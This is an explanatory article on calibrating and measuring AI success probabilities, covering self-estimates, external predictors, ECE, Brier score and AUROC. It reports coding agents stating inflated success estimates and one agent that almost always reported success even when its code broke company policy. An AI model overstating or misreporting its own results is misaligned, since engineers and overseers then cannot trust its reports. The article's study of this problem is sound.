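# Calibration and Uncertainty Estimation of Success Probabilities in AI Models: Self-Estimates and External Predictors

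## What does it mean to predict whether an AI system will succeed?

Many AI systems attach a probability to the next word of a sentence, the label on an image, or the correctness of a finished piece of work. Uncertainty estimation is the study of how to obtain these probabilities. They are calibrated when they match actual success rates, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out well. The estimates can come from the system itself or from a separate predictor built from records of past successes and failures. People use them to decide which outputs to accept, which to check, and which tasks not to give the system.

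An engineer asks a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands, to repair a fault in a login service. The agent returns a patch (a set of changes to the code) and estimates a 92% chance that it works. The engineer can accept the patch or spend half an hour checking it. Suppose that a faulty patch takes five hours to clean up if she accepts it, and that a check always catches the fault. If the 92% is accurate, skipping the check loses her 8% of five hours on average, or 24 minutes, so she should skip it. If only half of the patches that receive 92% work, skipping the check loses her two and a half hours on average, so she should check.

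*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that failed after agents built on the same model had predicted it would probably succeed. They put its chance of success at 72% before any code was written, 78% during the work and 92% once the patch was complete. Another agent, told to look for bugs, estimated 85%.

The subject system is the AI system whose success is being predicted. A success probability is the estimated chance that the subject system gets an answer or a task right. A self-estimate is a success probability that the subject system itself produces. An external predictor is a separate model that predicts the subject system's success from past results.

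### Where the numbers come from

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph, it returns a number for every class, with the numbers adding up to 100%. The class with the highest number is its answer, and people commonly read that number as its confidence. An individual answer can be wrong even when its number is high. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

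EfficientNet is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants a training algorithm has adjusted on examples. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called internal activations. These can contain information that is missing from the output, so a researcher with access to them can try to estimate a success probability directly from them.

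A language model is a neural network for text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any beginning it computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "Paris is the capital of", nearly all of the probability should fall on "France". To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

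$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network so that its next-token probabilities match, as closely as possible, how a huge body of text continues. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, then usually apply reinforcement learning, which gives each response a score (the reward) and adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely.

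Pretraining and post-training have different objectives. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that a reward attaches to a single response, not to a probability distribution. A model earns the most reward by putting all its probability on the best-scoring response. Developers limit this tendency by adding a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained probabilities. Still, the probabilities a post-trained model outputs need not mean the same thing as the base model's, even though they are the same kind of number.

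### The next token, the right answer and the finished task

The probability a language model assigns to the word "heads" can differ from the probability that a coin lands heads. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A base model that continues the sentence "The coin landed on" reproduces how often people write each word, and language models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt describes a fair coin. A post-trained model that has to predict the flip should answer "heads" every time, because that guess is right most often, so its probability for the word should approach 100%. To get the 60%, the user has to ask the model for the probability of heads. Language models also tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention in writing that a banana is yellow.

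The chance that an answer is correct is separate from the chance that the model produces it. Suppose two models are asked when a certain Mark Bils was born. One replies "March 22, 1958", and the other gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. If neither has a better guess, both should give this date every time, even if it has only a 40% chance of being right. The chance of producing an answer is also split among its different wordings. "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads" are the same answer, so the probability of either string alone is lower than the probability that the model gives that answer.

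There is no simple way to calculate an agent's chance of completing a whole task from its token probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues worked with SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks whose solutions change 107 lines across about four files on average. One attempt can take a quarter of an hour of reading, editing and running commands. If a task took 50 steps, each 99% reliable and independent of the rest, the agent would succeed about 61% of the time. But the steps in real tasks aren't independent, because agents repair some of their mistakes and one early misreading can spoil everything that follows. Kaddour and colleagues therefore define the quantity directly as the probability that the agent will succeed, given the information available when the estimate is requested.

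Someone also has to decide what counts as success, and the agent may not have access to that standard. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) studies an agent that wrote code to do jobs in a company's business software. The agent could use error messages to correct faulty code, but it got no error message when its code ran smoothly and broke a company policy. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, mediocre or wrong. A good estimate of whether the code would run would have been of little use to the company, because code that ran could still break its policies.

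### What a good success probability looks like

Calibration can only be judged over many cases. One failed patch does not show that a 92% estimate was wrong, since 8 in every 100 patches with that estimate should fail. The engineer needs a record of how often patches given a 92% chance of success have worked.

A predictor can easily be calibrated without having discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, imagine six self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of their journeys. A predictor that gives every journey a 62.5% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a journey. For one of the cars, success depends largely on how winding the road is, so a predictor that takes the road into account can give low probabilities to the journeys that will fail and high ones to the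 others.

A predictor can also discriminate without being calibrated. Suppose a predictor gives 99% to every patch that will work and 98% to every patch that will fail. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its probabilities for the failures are far too high. A mapping based on past results would fix this by changing 98% to a value near zero. No mapping can make the predictor that always gives 62.5% discriminate, because every patch would still get the same number.

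Overconfidence means stating probabilities that are on average higher than the observed success rate. When Kaddour and colleagues had agents built on Gemini 3 Pro review patches from the same model, the agents' average estimate was 77%, but 22% of the patches worked. Wagner and Abend warn that some reported overconfidence is a category error. If a post-trained model is supposed to concentrate probability on its best guess, then its probability of producing that guess will exceed the guess's chance of being right, even when the model is working as intended. This objection applies to studies that infer confidence from token probabilities, but not to the Gemini figures, because those agents stated their probability of success directly.

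Even a perfect predictor would rarely answer 0% or 100%, because some uncertainty remains however much the predictor knows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The toss of a fair coin is aleatoric, since knowing more about coins doesn't help anyone predict how it will land. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic, because they could look the word up in a dictionary and learn that it means head. The percentage alone doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is involved. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate 20% from hardly any data.

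The engineer's problem involves both kinds of uncertainty. An agent picks its tokens partly at random, so it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Before the run, that part of the uncertainty is due to chance. Once the patch exists, whether it works is settled, and the right test would remove most of the remaining uncertainty. How much uncertainty counts as chance depends on the information available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap heavily when the learner has one feature of each case but can be cleanly separated when it has a second.

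The source of the uncertainty matters to the engineer only if she has time to find out more before deciding. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how coding agents could similarly use their own uncertainty to decide whether to look at more files, commit to a fix or ask the user.

### Who predicts, and when

Zhou and colleagues distinguish three possible predictors: a human, the subject system itself, and an external model. Each can predict before the subject system runs or after it has produced an output. Predicting afterwards is easier because the predictor can also use the output. But by then the user has paid for the run, and with some systems a failure may already have caused harm.

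People often predict whether an AI system will succeed. A user who doesn't ask a chatbot a question because they expect a poor reply has made a forecast, and so has one who reads the reply and discards it. People are not especially good at this. In earlier work that Zhou and colleagues summarise, human ratings of a question's difficulty correlated well with language models' failures, but people made little use of difficulty when they had to spot wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues also describe work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who ran two online experiments and a trial with a parenting chatbot. Participants judged the AI as they would judge a person. One mistake on a question that looked easy made them distrust it, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. Their forecasts had an average Brier score (the mean squared gap between probability and outcome, where lower is better)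 of about 0.25, and answering "50%" every time scores exactly 0.25. A calibrated predictor would have scored about 0.15.

The system whose success is being predicted can supply an estimate in several ways. After a run, researchers can use its token probabilities or activations, ask it the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree, or ask how confident it is. They can also ask for its confidence before the run. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, the agent that gave the first estimate could read the code base but could not change or run anything.

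An external predictor can learn from a table of past tasks and their results, or it can be a second language model that is prompted to make predictions without further training. Researchers call a predictor an assessor if it sees only the new task and not the system's answer, which means it can make its forecast without running the system. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, April 2026) announces a study in *Nature* that takes this approach, using a profile of each AI model's abilities to predict its results on unfamiliar tasks. Other external predictors, such as verifiers and content filters, judge the system's output.

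With agents, a prediction can also come partway through a task, before the next action. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), after an agent writes code but before the code runs, a small separate model predicts whether it will run without an error. The small model reads only the agent's text.

### Five claims about self-estimates

Researchers disagree about whether an AI system's own estimates or external predictors deserve more trust. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues (2023) proposed a research field devoted to predicting where AI systems succeed, and contrasted it with the older practice of letting systems estimate their own uncertainty. The final version, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, grants that well-calibrated self-estimates can be powerful predictors but rates them "generally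 less versatile" than independent ones.

1. Self-estimates are tied to the model that makes them. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues wrote that their approach, unlike self-estimation, "is not model-dependent". The 2026 wording is more careful: self-estimation "usually depends on particular machine learning techniques", while external prediction suits any kind of AI, from deep learning to planning algorithms. A method that reads next-token probabilities, for instance, has nothing to read in a route planner.

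2. The subject system must run before it can yield a self-estimate. A language model has no token probabilities for an answer that it has not begun to generate, so the user pays for the answer before learning whether it was worth having. The final version adds that estimates for single tokens or actions cannot reliably anticipate the success of a whole task before it starts. Zhou and colleagues concede that external predictors which wait for the output carry the same cost.

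3. A self-estimate draws only on what that system has seen. An external predictor can also learn from the results of other systems. If several stronger models have failed at a task, a weaker one will probably fail too, and the weaker model's own training data may contain no trace of those failures.

4. Asking a system to predict itself creates conflicting training goals. Developers want the system to do its job well and also to forecast its results well, and training may trade one for the other. The extreme case is a system that always fails, which is perfectly predictable. Zhou and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop between the system and its user, which they link to deception and manipulation.

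5. Self-estimates generally cover success and nothing else. A user may care just as much whether an output is safe or fair, how much energy the system will consume, or how long it will take to respond. With external prediction, one can train a separate predictor for each of these outcomes, provided that someone has recorded it in past cases.

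## How is the quality of a predicted probability measured?

A coding agent attempts ten tasks and completes six. Forecaster A gave every task a 60% chance of success. Forecaster B gave 90% to each of the six tasks that succeeded and 60% to each of the four that failed. A's forecast matches the success rate exactly. Neither of B's forecasts does, because all of the tasks given 90% succeeded and none of the tasks given 60% did.

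The engineer with the login patch would still rather have B. A check takes her half an hour and a faulty patch loses her five hours, so checking saves time on average only when the chance that a patch works is below 90%. With A, she spends five hours checking all ten patches. With B, she can accept the six patches at 90%, all of which work, and spend two hours checking the other four. A good set of measures should show both what is wrong with B and why she prefers it.

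### Calibration error

Write $p$ for the stated probability and $y$ for the outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it uses,

$$\Pr(y=1\mid p=v)=v$$

Calibration is a weaker condition than it looks. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that two calibrated forecasters can give tomorrow different chances of rain, such as 60% and 30%, because each number describes the average over a different set of days. Calibration also holds only on average over the whole population, so a forecaster can be calibrated over all patches but far too optimistic about patches to one old module, if such patches are few.

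To measure how far a forecaster is from this condition, researchers usually sort its predictions into bins of similar probability and compare each bin's average prediction with its success rate. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Naeini and colleagues introduced in 2015. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(k)-\mathrm{conf}(k)\bigr|$$

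where $n_k$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $k$, $\mathrm{acc}(k)$ is the share of them that succeed and $\mathrm{conf}(k)$ is their average stated probability. A has one occupied bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. For B, six tenths of the tasks have a gap of 0.1 and four tenths have a gap of 0.6, which gives 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30.

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

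$$\mathrm{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(k)-\mathrm{conf}(k)\bigr)^2}$$

For B this is √0.15, or about 0.39. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) prefer the squared version in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* because it gives more weight to very badly calibrated predictions, which tend to do the most harm.

Neither number shows the direction of the error. B's average forecast is 78% and the success rate is 60%, so B is overconfident overall, even though its 90% forecasts were too low. A calibration plot shows the direction of the error in each bin by plotting the success rate against the average prediction. For classifiers with many classes, researchers usually apply these measures only to the class the model chose. This is enough for evaluating a success probability, but not for a doctor who also wants to rely on the 10% probability the model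 gave to an aggressive cancer.

### Ranking successes above failures

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Take every possible pair of one success and one failure. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the success had the higher probability, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(p_{\text{success}}>p_{\text{failure}})+\tfrac12\Pr(p_{\text{success}}=p_{\text{failure}})$$

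Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. B orders all of them correctly and scores 1. A ties on all 24, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) notes that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. A surgeon who operates when the probability exceeds a fixed threshold needs to know about this underestimate as well as the AUROC.

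### Scores that favour the true belief

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was looking for a way to grade rain forecasts that forecasters could not exploit by announcing something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

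Brier's original score added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. On the ten tasks, A's modern score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24 and B's is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.15. B's score is better because lower is better.

To see why nobody can exploit the score, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of success is $q$ but states $p$. The squared error it should expect is

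$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p=q$, so reporting any probability other than its true belief worsens the forecaster's expected score. A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule, and the property makes it a candidate for a training reward.

Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Under average absolute error, a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$ expects an error of $q(1-p)+(1-q)p=q+(1-2q)p$, which falls as $p$ rises whenever $q$ is above one half. Forecaster A believes the probability is 60% but would do best to report 100% every time, which would cut its average error on the ten tasks from 0.48 to 0.40.

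Log loss is the other common proper score, and the one that most neural networks minimise in training:

$$\mathrm{LL}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

The log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. Predicting 99.9% for a task that fails adds almost 1 to the Brier score's sum of squared errors, and 1 is the most a single task can add. The same prediction adds 6.9 to the sum in the log loss, and predicting 100% for a task that fails makes the log loss infinite.

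| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0 |

### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives his result for forecasts that take $K$ distinct values $P_k$. With $\bar y_k$ for the success rate among the $n_k$ cases that received $P_k$, and $\bar y$ for the overall success rate,

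$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a low value is good despite its name. Resolution measures how much the success rate differs between forecast values, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the tasks. With six successes in ten, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every forecaster.

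A scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, with no calibration error and no resolution. B scores 0.15 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.15. B has the highest possible resolution, so its entire score is calibration error.

Siegert's derivation shows that reliability is the amount by which the Brier score falls when each forecast value is replaced with the success rate observed for it. For B, replacing 90% with 100% and 60% with 0% lowers the score from 0.15 to zero, though ten tasks are far too few to trust this mapping on an eleventh. A's score stays at 0.24 because A is already calibrated, but like the predictor that gave every car journey 62.5%, it doesn't help in choosing.

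Brier made much the same point in 1950, writing that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies was not enough to show how useful the forecasts were. Researchers still sometimes overlook this. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took an image classifier that was right 85% of the time and replaced all of its confidences with one number, its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. On 40,000 other images, its ECE fell from 9.4% to 0.2%, lower than with any of the standard recalibration methods they tried. The modified classifier works like forecaster A. Its Brier score over all 1,000 classes rose from 0.23 to 0.28, although part of that rise came from spreading the leftover probability evenly over the other 999 classes. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers whose main results were accuracy and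 ECE, which together can't reveal that a model gives every prediction the same confidence.

### What ECE gets wrong

ECE also depends on where the bins lie. If one bin covers everything from 50% to 100%, all of B's forecasts fall into it. Their average is 78% against a success rate of 60%, so B's ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.18 for the same forecasts. A third forecaster, C, gives 50% to the six successes and 75% to the four failures. C's average forecast is exactly 60%, so with that single bin C's ECE is 0, the same as A's. But C ranks every failure above every success, so C's AUROC is 0, and C's Brier score is 0.375.

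Errors cancelled inside C's bin, and this can happen with any choice of bins. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that for any set of bins and any model with a continuous range of outputs, there are data on which the binned error is 0 while the true root-mean-square error is at least 0.49. With unlimited data, binning can understate the error but not overstate it. In their experiment on an ImageNet classifier whose probabilities they had already adjusted, the measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and more than twice that with finer bins.

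Using more bins also leaves fewer cases in each, which raises the measured error for a different reason. A forecaster who gives 60% to tasks with a 60% chance of success usually won't see exactly six successes in ten. The gap between the forecast and the observed success rate averages 0.12 over ten tasks and about 0.012 over a thousand. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance differences don't cancel out. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins each time, and the measured ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which makes models that need no correction the hardest to recognise.

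The bias in ECE has partial remedies. Roelofs and colleagues found that ECE estimates are less biased when bins hold equal numbers of cases than when they have equal width. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives upper bounds on the bias and identifies the number of bins that minimises those bounds. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting a correction to the forecasts and then measuring, on separate data, how much the correction improves them. A badly fitted correction can only lower this estimate of calibration error, whereas noise raises the estimate in ordinary ECE.

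No method of estimating calibration error works in every case. If a model can output any number in some range, each number may appear only once, and a single outcome is very little evidence about a success rate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise form of this result for models whose outputs cover an interval around 50%. However large the sample, any method of estimating the squared calibration error will be off by about an eighth on average for some data source. Estimating the error therefore requires an assumption, usually that the true success rate doesn't change sharply between nearby forecast values.

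Their own measure, rankECE, uses that assumption without any bins. It sorts the cases by forecast, multiplies each case's error $y-p$ by its neighbour's, and averages the products. The products are positive on average where forecasts are consistently too high or too low, because neighbouring errors tend to share a sign, and they average out to zero where the errors are only chance. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared error. For B it gives 0.107, against 0.15.

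### Distance from calibration

Suppose A changes its forecasts from 60% to 60.1% for the six successes and 59.9% for the four failures. Its Brier score barely changes, from 0.240 to 0.239, but its ECE, computed with a separate bin for each forecast value, jumps from 0 to 0.48.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use a similar example with two cases, one success and one failure, and forecasts just above and just below 50%. With equal-width bins, the ECE is then close to one half if the number of bins is even, because a boundary falls between the two forecasts, and 0 if it is odd. This is not just a curiosity, since a neural network will typically output a slightly different number for every input. They propose to measure instead how far the forecasts $f$ would have to move to become calibrated:

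$$\mathrm{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-g(x)\bigr|$$

The nudged version of A is 0.001 from calibration, because moving every forecast back by a tenth of a percentage point restores the original. B is 0.18 from calibration. The nearest calibrated forecaster to B is A, which B would match if six of its forecasts moved from 90% to 60% and the other four stayed the same. So distance from calibration cannot measure usefulness either, since the shortest way to calibrate B would remove all the information in its forecasts.

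Finding the nearest calibrated forecaster requires knowledge of the inputs, not just the forecasts and outcomes. Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster proposed in 2008, gets around this:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\sup_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(p)\,(y-p)\bigr]$$

Here $w$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. The formula would give ECE without the limit on the slope, as *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) notes, because $w$ would be 1 wherever the forecasts are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. With the limit, forecasts of 59.9% and 60.1% must get almost the same weight, so their errors offset each other. The nudged A then scores below 0.001 and B scores 0.20.

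According to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), this is essentially the best approximation anyone can compute from forecasts and outcomes alone. It is still loose, because the true distance can be as large as roughly the square root of the measured value. A measured value of 0.01 is therefore compatible with a true distance of around 0.1.

A related measure, SmoothECE, replaces the bins with a bell-shaped weighting that averages the errors of nearby forecasts. The width of the bell needs no tuning because the method sets it equal to the resulting calibration error (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used SmoothECE to measure the calibration of language models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Błasiok and colleagues suggest a method for people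 who want to keep their bins, which is to shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result.

Whether the jump in ECE is a defect depends on what the user could do with the forecasts. If the engineer trusts the stated 60.1% and 59.9%, she checks all ten patches. If she had noticed that patches at 60.1% always work, she would check only four and save three hours. Gopalan and Hu describe a measure of the payoff people lose by trusting the stated numbers instead of using the best rule for acting on them. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the largest such loss over all possible decisions lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. The high ECE of the nudged A therefore reflects a real loss, but only someone with a long record of past forecasts could avoid it.

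### Answering only above a threshold

A user can accept an output only when its probability reaches some threshold $t$, and give the remaining cases to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. It has two quantities to trade off:

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\Pr(p\ge t)\qquad\quad \text{selective risk}(t)=\Pr(y=0\mid p\ge t)$$

Coverage is the share of cases accepted, and selective risk is the failure rate among them. Lowering the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. With B and a threshold of 80%, coverage is 60% and the risk is 0. Accepting every case raises the risk to 40%. With A, the user can only accept every case or none, and accepting every case again gives a risk of 40%.

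The curve depends only on the order of the forecasts, so B's miscalibration doesn't change it. But miscalibration matters to anyone who has to choose a threshold in advance. A user who accepts patches with at least a 60% chance of success, and relies on B's forecasts, will accept four patches that all fail.

People often summarise the curve by the area under it, but this area depends on how it is calculated. B's curve has only two points. A straight line between them gives an area of 0.08, while rejecting tied cases in random order gives 0.094 on average. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one program treated tied cases as separate decisions, which added noise. Another let the risk drop to zero below the lowest coverage a method could reach, which favours forecasters like A that can't go below full coverage.

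The area also weights mistakes at the top of the ranking heavily. If the most confident answer is wrong and the next two are right, the selective risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50% and 33%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) replaces selective risk with the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, so in a set of ten cases that mistake counts as 10% at every coverage level. The area under this revised curve depends only on AUROC and accuracy, and is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B.

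### Comparing systems that differ in accuracy

The forecasts so far all concerned the same agent and the same ten tasks, but people also use ECE to rank different systems by the quality of their self-estimates, which can be very misleading. If a system gets 95 of 100 answers right and reports 100% confidence in every one, its ECE is 0.05. If another gets 60 of 100 right and assigns its confidence the way B does, its ECE is 0.30. The first system looks six times better by ECE, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the five wrong answers. When a system always reports 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate, so making it more accurate lowers its ECE without improving its self-estimates.

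Sampling noise biases the comparison in the same direction. Suppose one forecaster always predicts 95%, another always predicts 60%, and these match the true success rates of their tasks. Both are perfectly calibrated, but over 100 tasks their measured ECE will average about 0.02 and 0.04, respectively.

Raw Brier scores have a similar problem, because the uncertainty term is 0.24 for a system that succeeds 60% of the time and 0.0475 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. Van Calster and colleagues describe a scaled version that corrects for this by dividing by the score of a constant forecast at the success rate:

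$$\text{scaled Brier score}=1-\frac{\mathrm{BS}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$$

A value of 0 means the forecasts are no better than the constant forecast, and 1 means they are perfect. The system that always reports certainty scores −0.05 and the one that resembles B scores 0.375, which reverses their ranking by ECE. Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because the few failures of a very accurate system may be harder to predict than the many failures of a weak one. This problem doesn't arise when both sets of forecasts are about the same outputs, as when an external predictor is compared with a system's self-estimates.

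## Why do different learning techniques give different probabilities?

Two classifiers trained on the same records can rank new cases in almost the same order and still give them very different probabilities. Learning techniques calculate these numbers differently, and some of the calculations aren't designed to estimate a success rate. This affects external predictors as much as self-estimates, because people build external predictors with the same techniques.

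Suppose the engineer has recorded a few features of each past patch and whether it worked. She trains a classifier on these records to predict whether the next patch will work.

### How each technique arrives at its number

Naive Bayes starts from the overall odds that a patch works. It then multiplies them by one factor for each feature $x_j$, which measures how much more common the feature is among working patches than among faulty ones:

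$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}\prod_j\frac{P(x_j\mid y=1)}{P(x_j\mid y=0)}$$

Suppose half of all patches work, and a clean test run is four times as common among patches that work as among those that don't. A clean run then moves the odds that a patch works from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. If the records contain the same run three times, as a test result, a green badge and a line in the build log, the two extra entries add no new information. But naive Bayes treats the three entries as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by four three times, which gives 64:1, or 98.5%.

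The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent among working patches and among faulty ones, and in real records they rarely are. When features overlap, the same evidence is counted more than once, which pushes the probabilities towards 0% and 100%. *Probability calibration*, a page in the manual of the programming library scikit-learn, shows this on data with two redundant features. Repeated counting can also rank patches wrongly, because a weak clue with a factor of 2, counted three times, contributes a factor of 8 and outweighs a single clue with a factor of 5.

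A support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin. Its output is a score proportional to a case's distance from that boundary, not a probability. During training, a case beyond the margin on the correct side adds no penalty, however far away it lies. Training therefore doesn't distinguish between a region where 90% of patches work and one where 99% do.

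The simplest way to turn these scores into numbers between 0 and 1 is to rescale them linearly so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the scores run from −4 to 4, a patch with a score of 2 gets 75%, regardless of what share of such patches work. If one unusual patch then scores 12, the patch with a score of 2 gets only 37.5%.

A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. The predicted probability for a new case is the share of training cases in its leaf that succeeded, so a leaf with three patches that all worked gives 100%. Because a leaf can hold so few cases, the probabilities from a single tree are erratic, and people usually combine many trees.

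Boosting trains trees one after another, focusing each new one on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and adds up their weighted votes. The later trees often vote the wrong way on easy cases. This is probably why the vote is seldom close to unanimous and why classic boosting gives few probabilities near 0% or 100%.

A random forest averages the outputs of trees trained separately, each on a random sample of the cases and with random subsets of the features. If a patch is certain to fail, the forest outputs 0% only if every tree does. If noise makes 10 of 100 trees output 100% while the rest output 0%, the forest outputs 10%, because no tree can output less than 0% to offset the errors. In scikit-learn's example, the forest's probabilities cluster around 20% and 90%.

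A neural network classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a network gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0, their softmax probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the scores raises the first probability to 87% without changing which class the network predicts. This cuts the log loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first class is correct, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second is. Training can therefore lower the loss on cases the network already gets right just by making the scores larger.

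Logistic regression is the simplest form of such a network. It computes a single weighted sum of the features and uses an S-shaped curve to turn that sum into a probability. It also minimises log loss. Its probabilities are usually good when the true success rate follows a curve of that shape.

### Ten techniques on eight problems

In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared ten learning techniques on eight two-class problems, including income prediction, letter recognition, particle physics and two medical tasks. For each problem, they trained many variants of each technique on the same 4,000 cases. They used another 1,000 cases to fit corrections to the predicted probabilities, and tested the models on a separate set of 4,366 to 35,222 cases, depending on the problem.

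Support vector machines, boosted trees and boosted stumps (trees with a single question) all placed most of their predictions in the middle of the range, so cases given high probabilities succeeded more often than predicted and cases given low ones less often. Boosted trees showed this pattern on seven of the eight problems. On the eighth, the best model used only four rounds of boosting, and the pattern appeared with more rounds.

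Naive Bayes had the opposite distortion. Neural networks, logistic regression and bagged trees (a forest whose trees can use all the features) were close to calibrated without any correction. Random forests were well calibrated on some problems and underconfident on others.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana then used the 1,000 spare cases to map each model's output to observed frequencies. Before this correction, random forests, bagged trees and neural networks gave the best probabilities. After it, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best ones. Boosted trees already had good discrimination before the correction. The correction also greatly improved naive Bayes, but it and single decision trees still trailed the better techniques.

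### Neural networks after 2005

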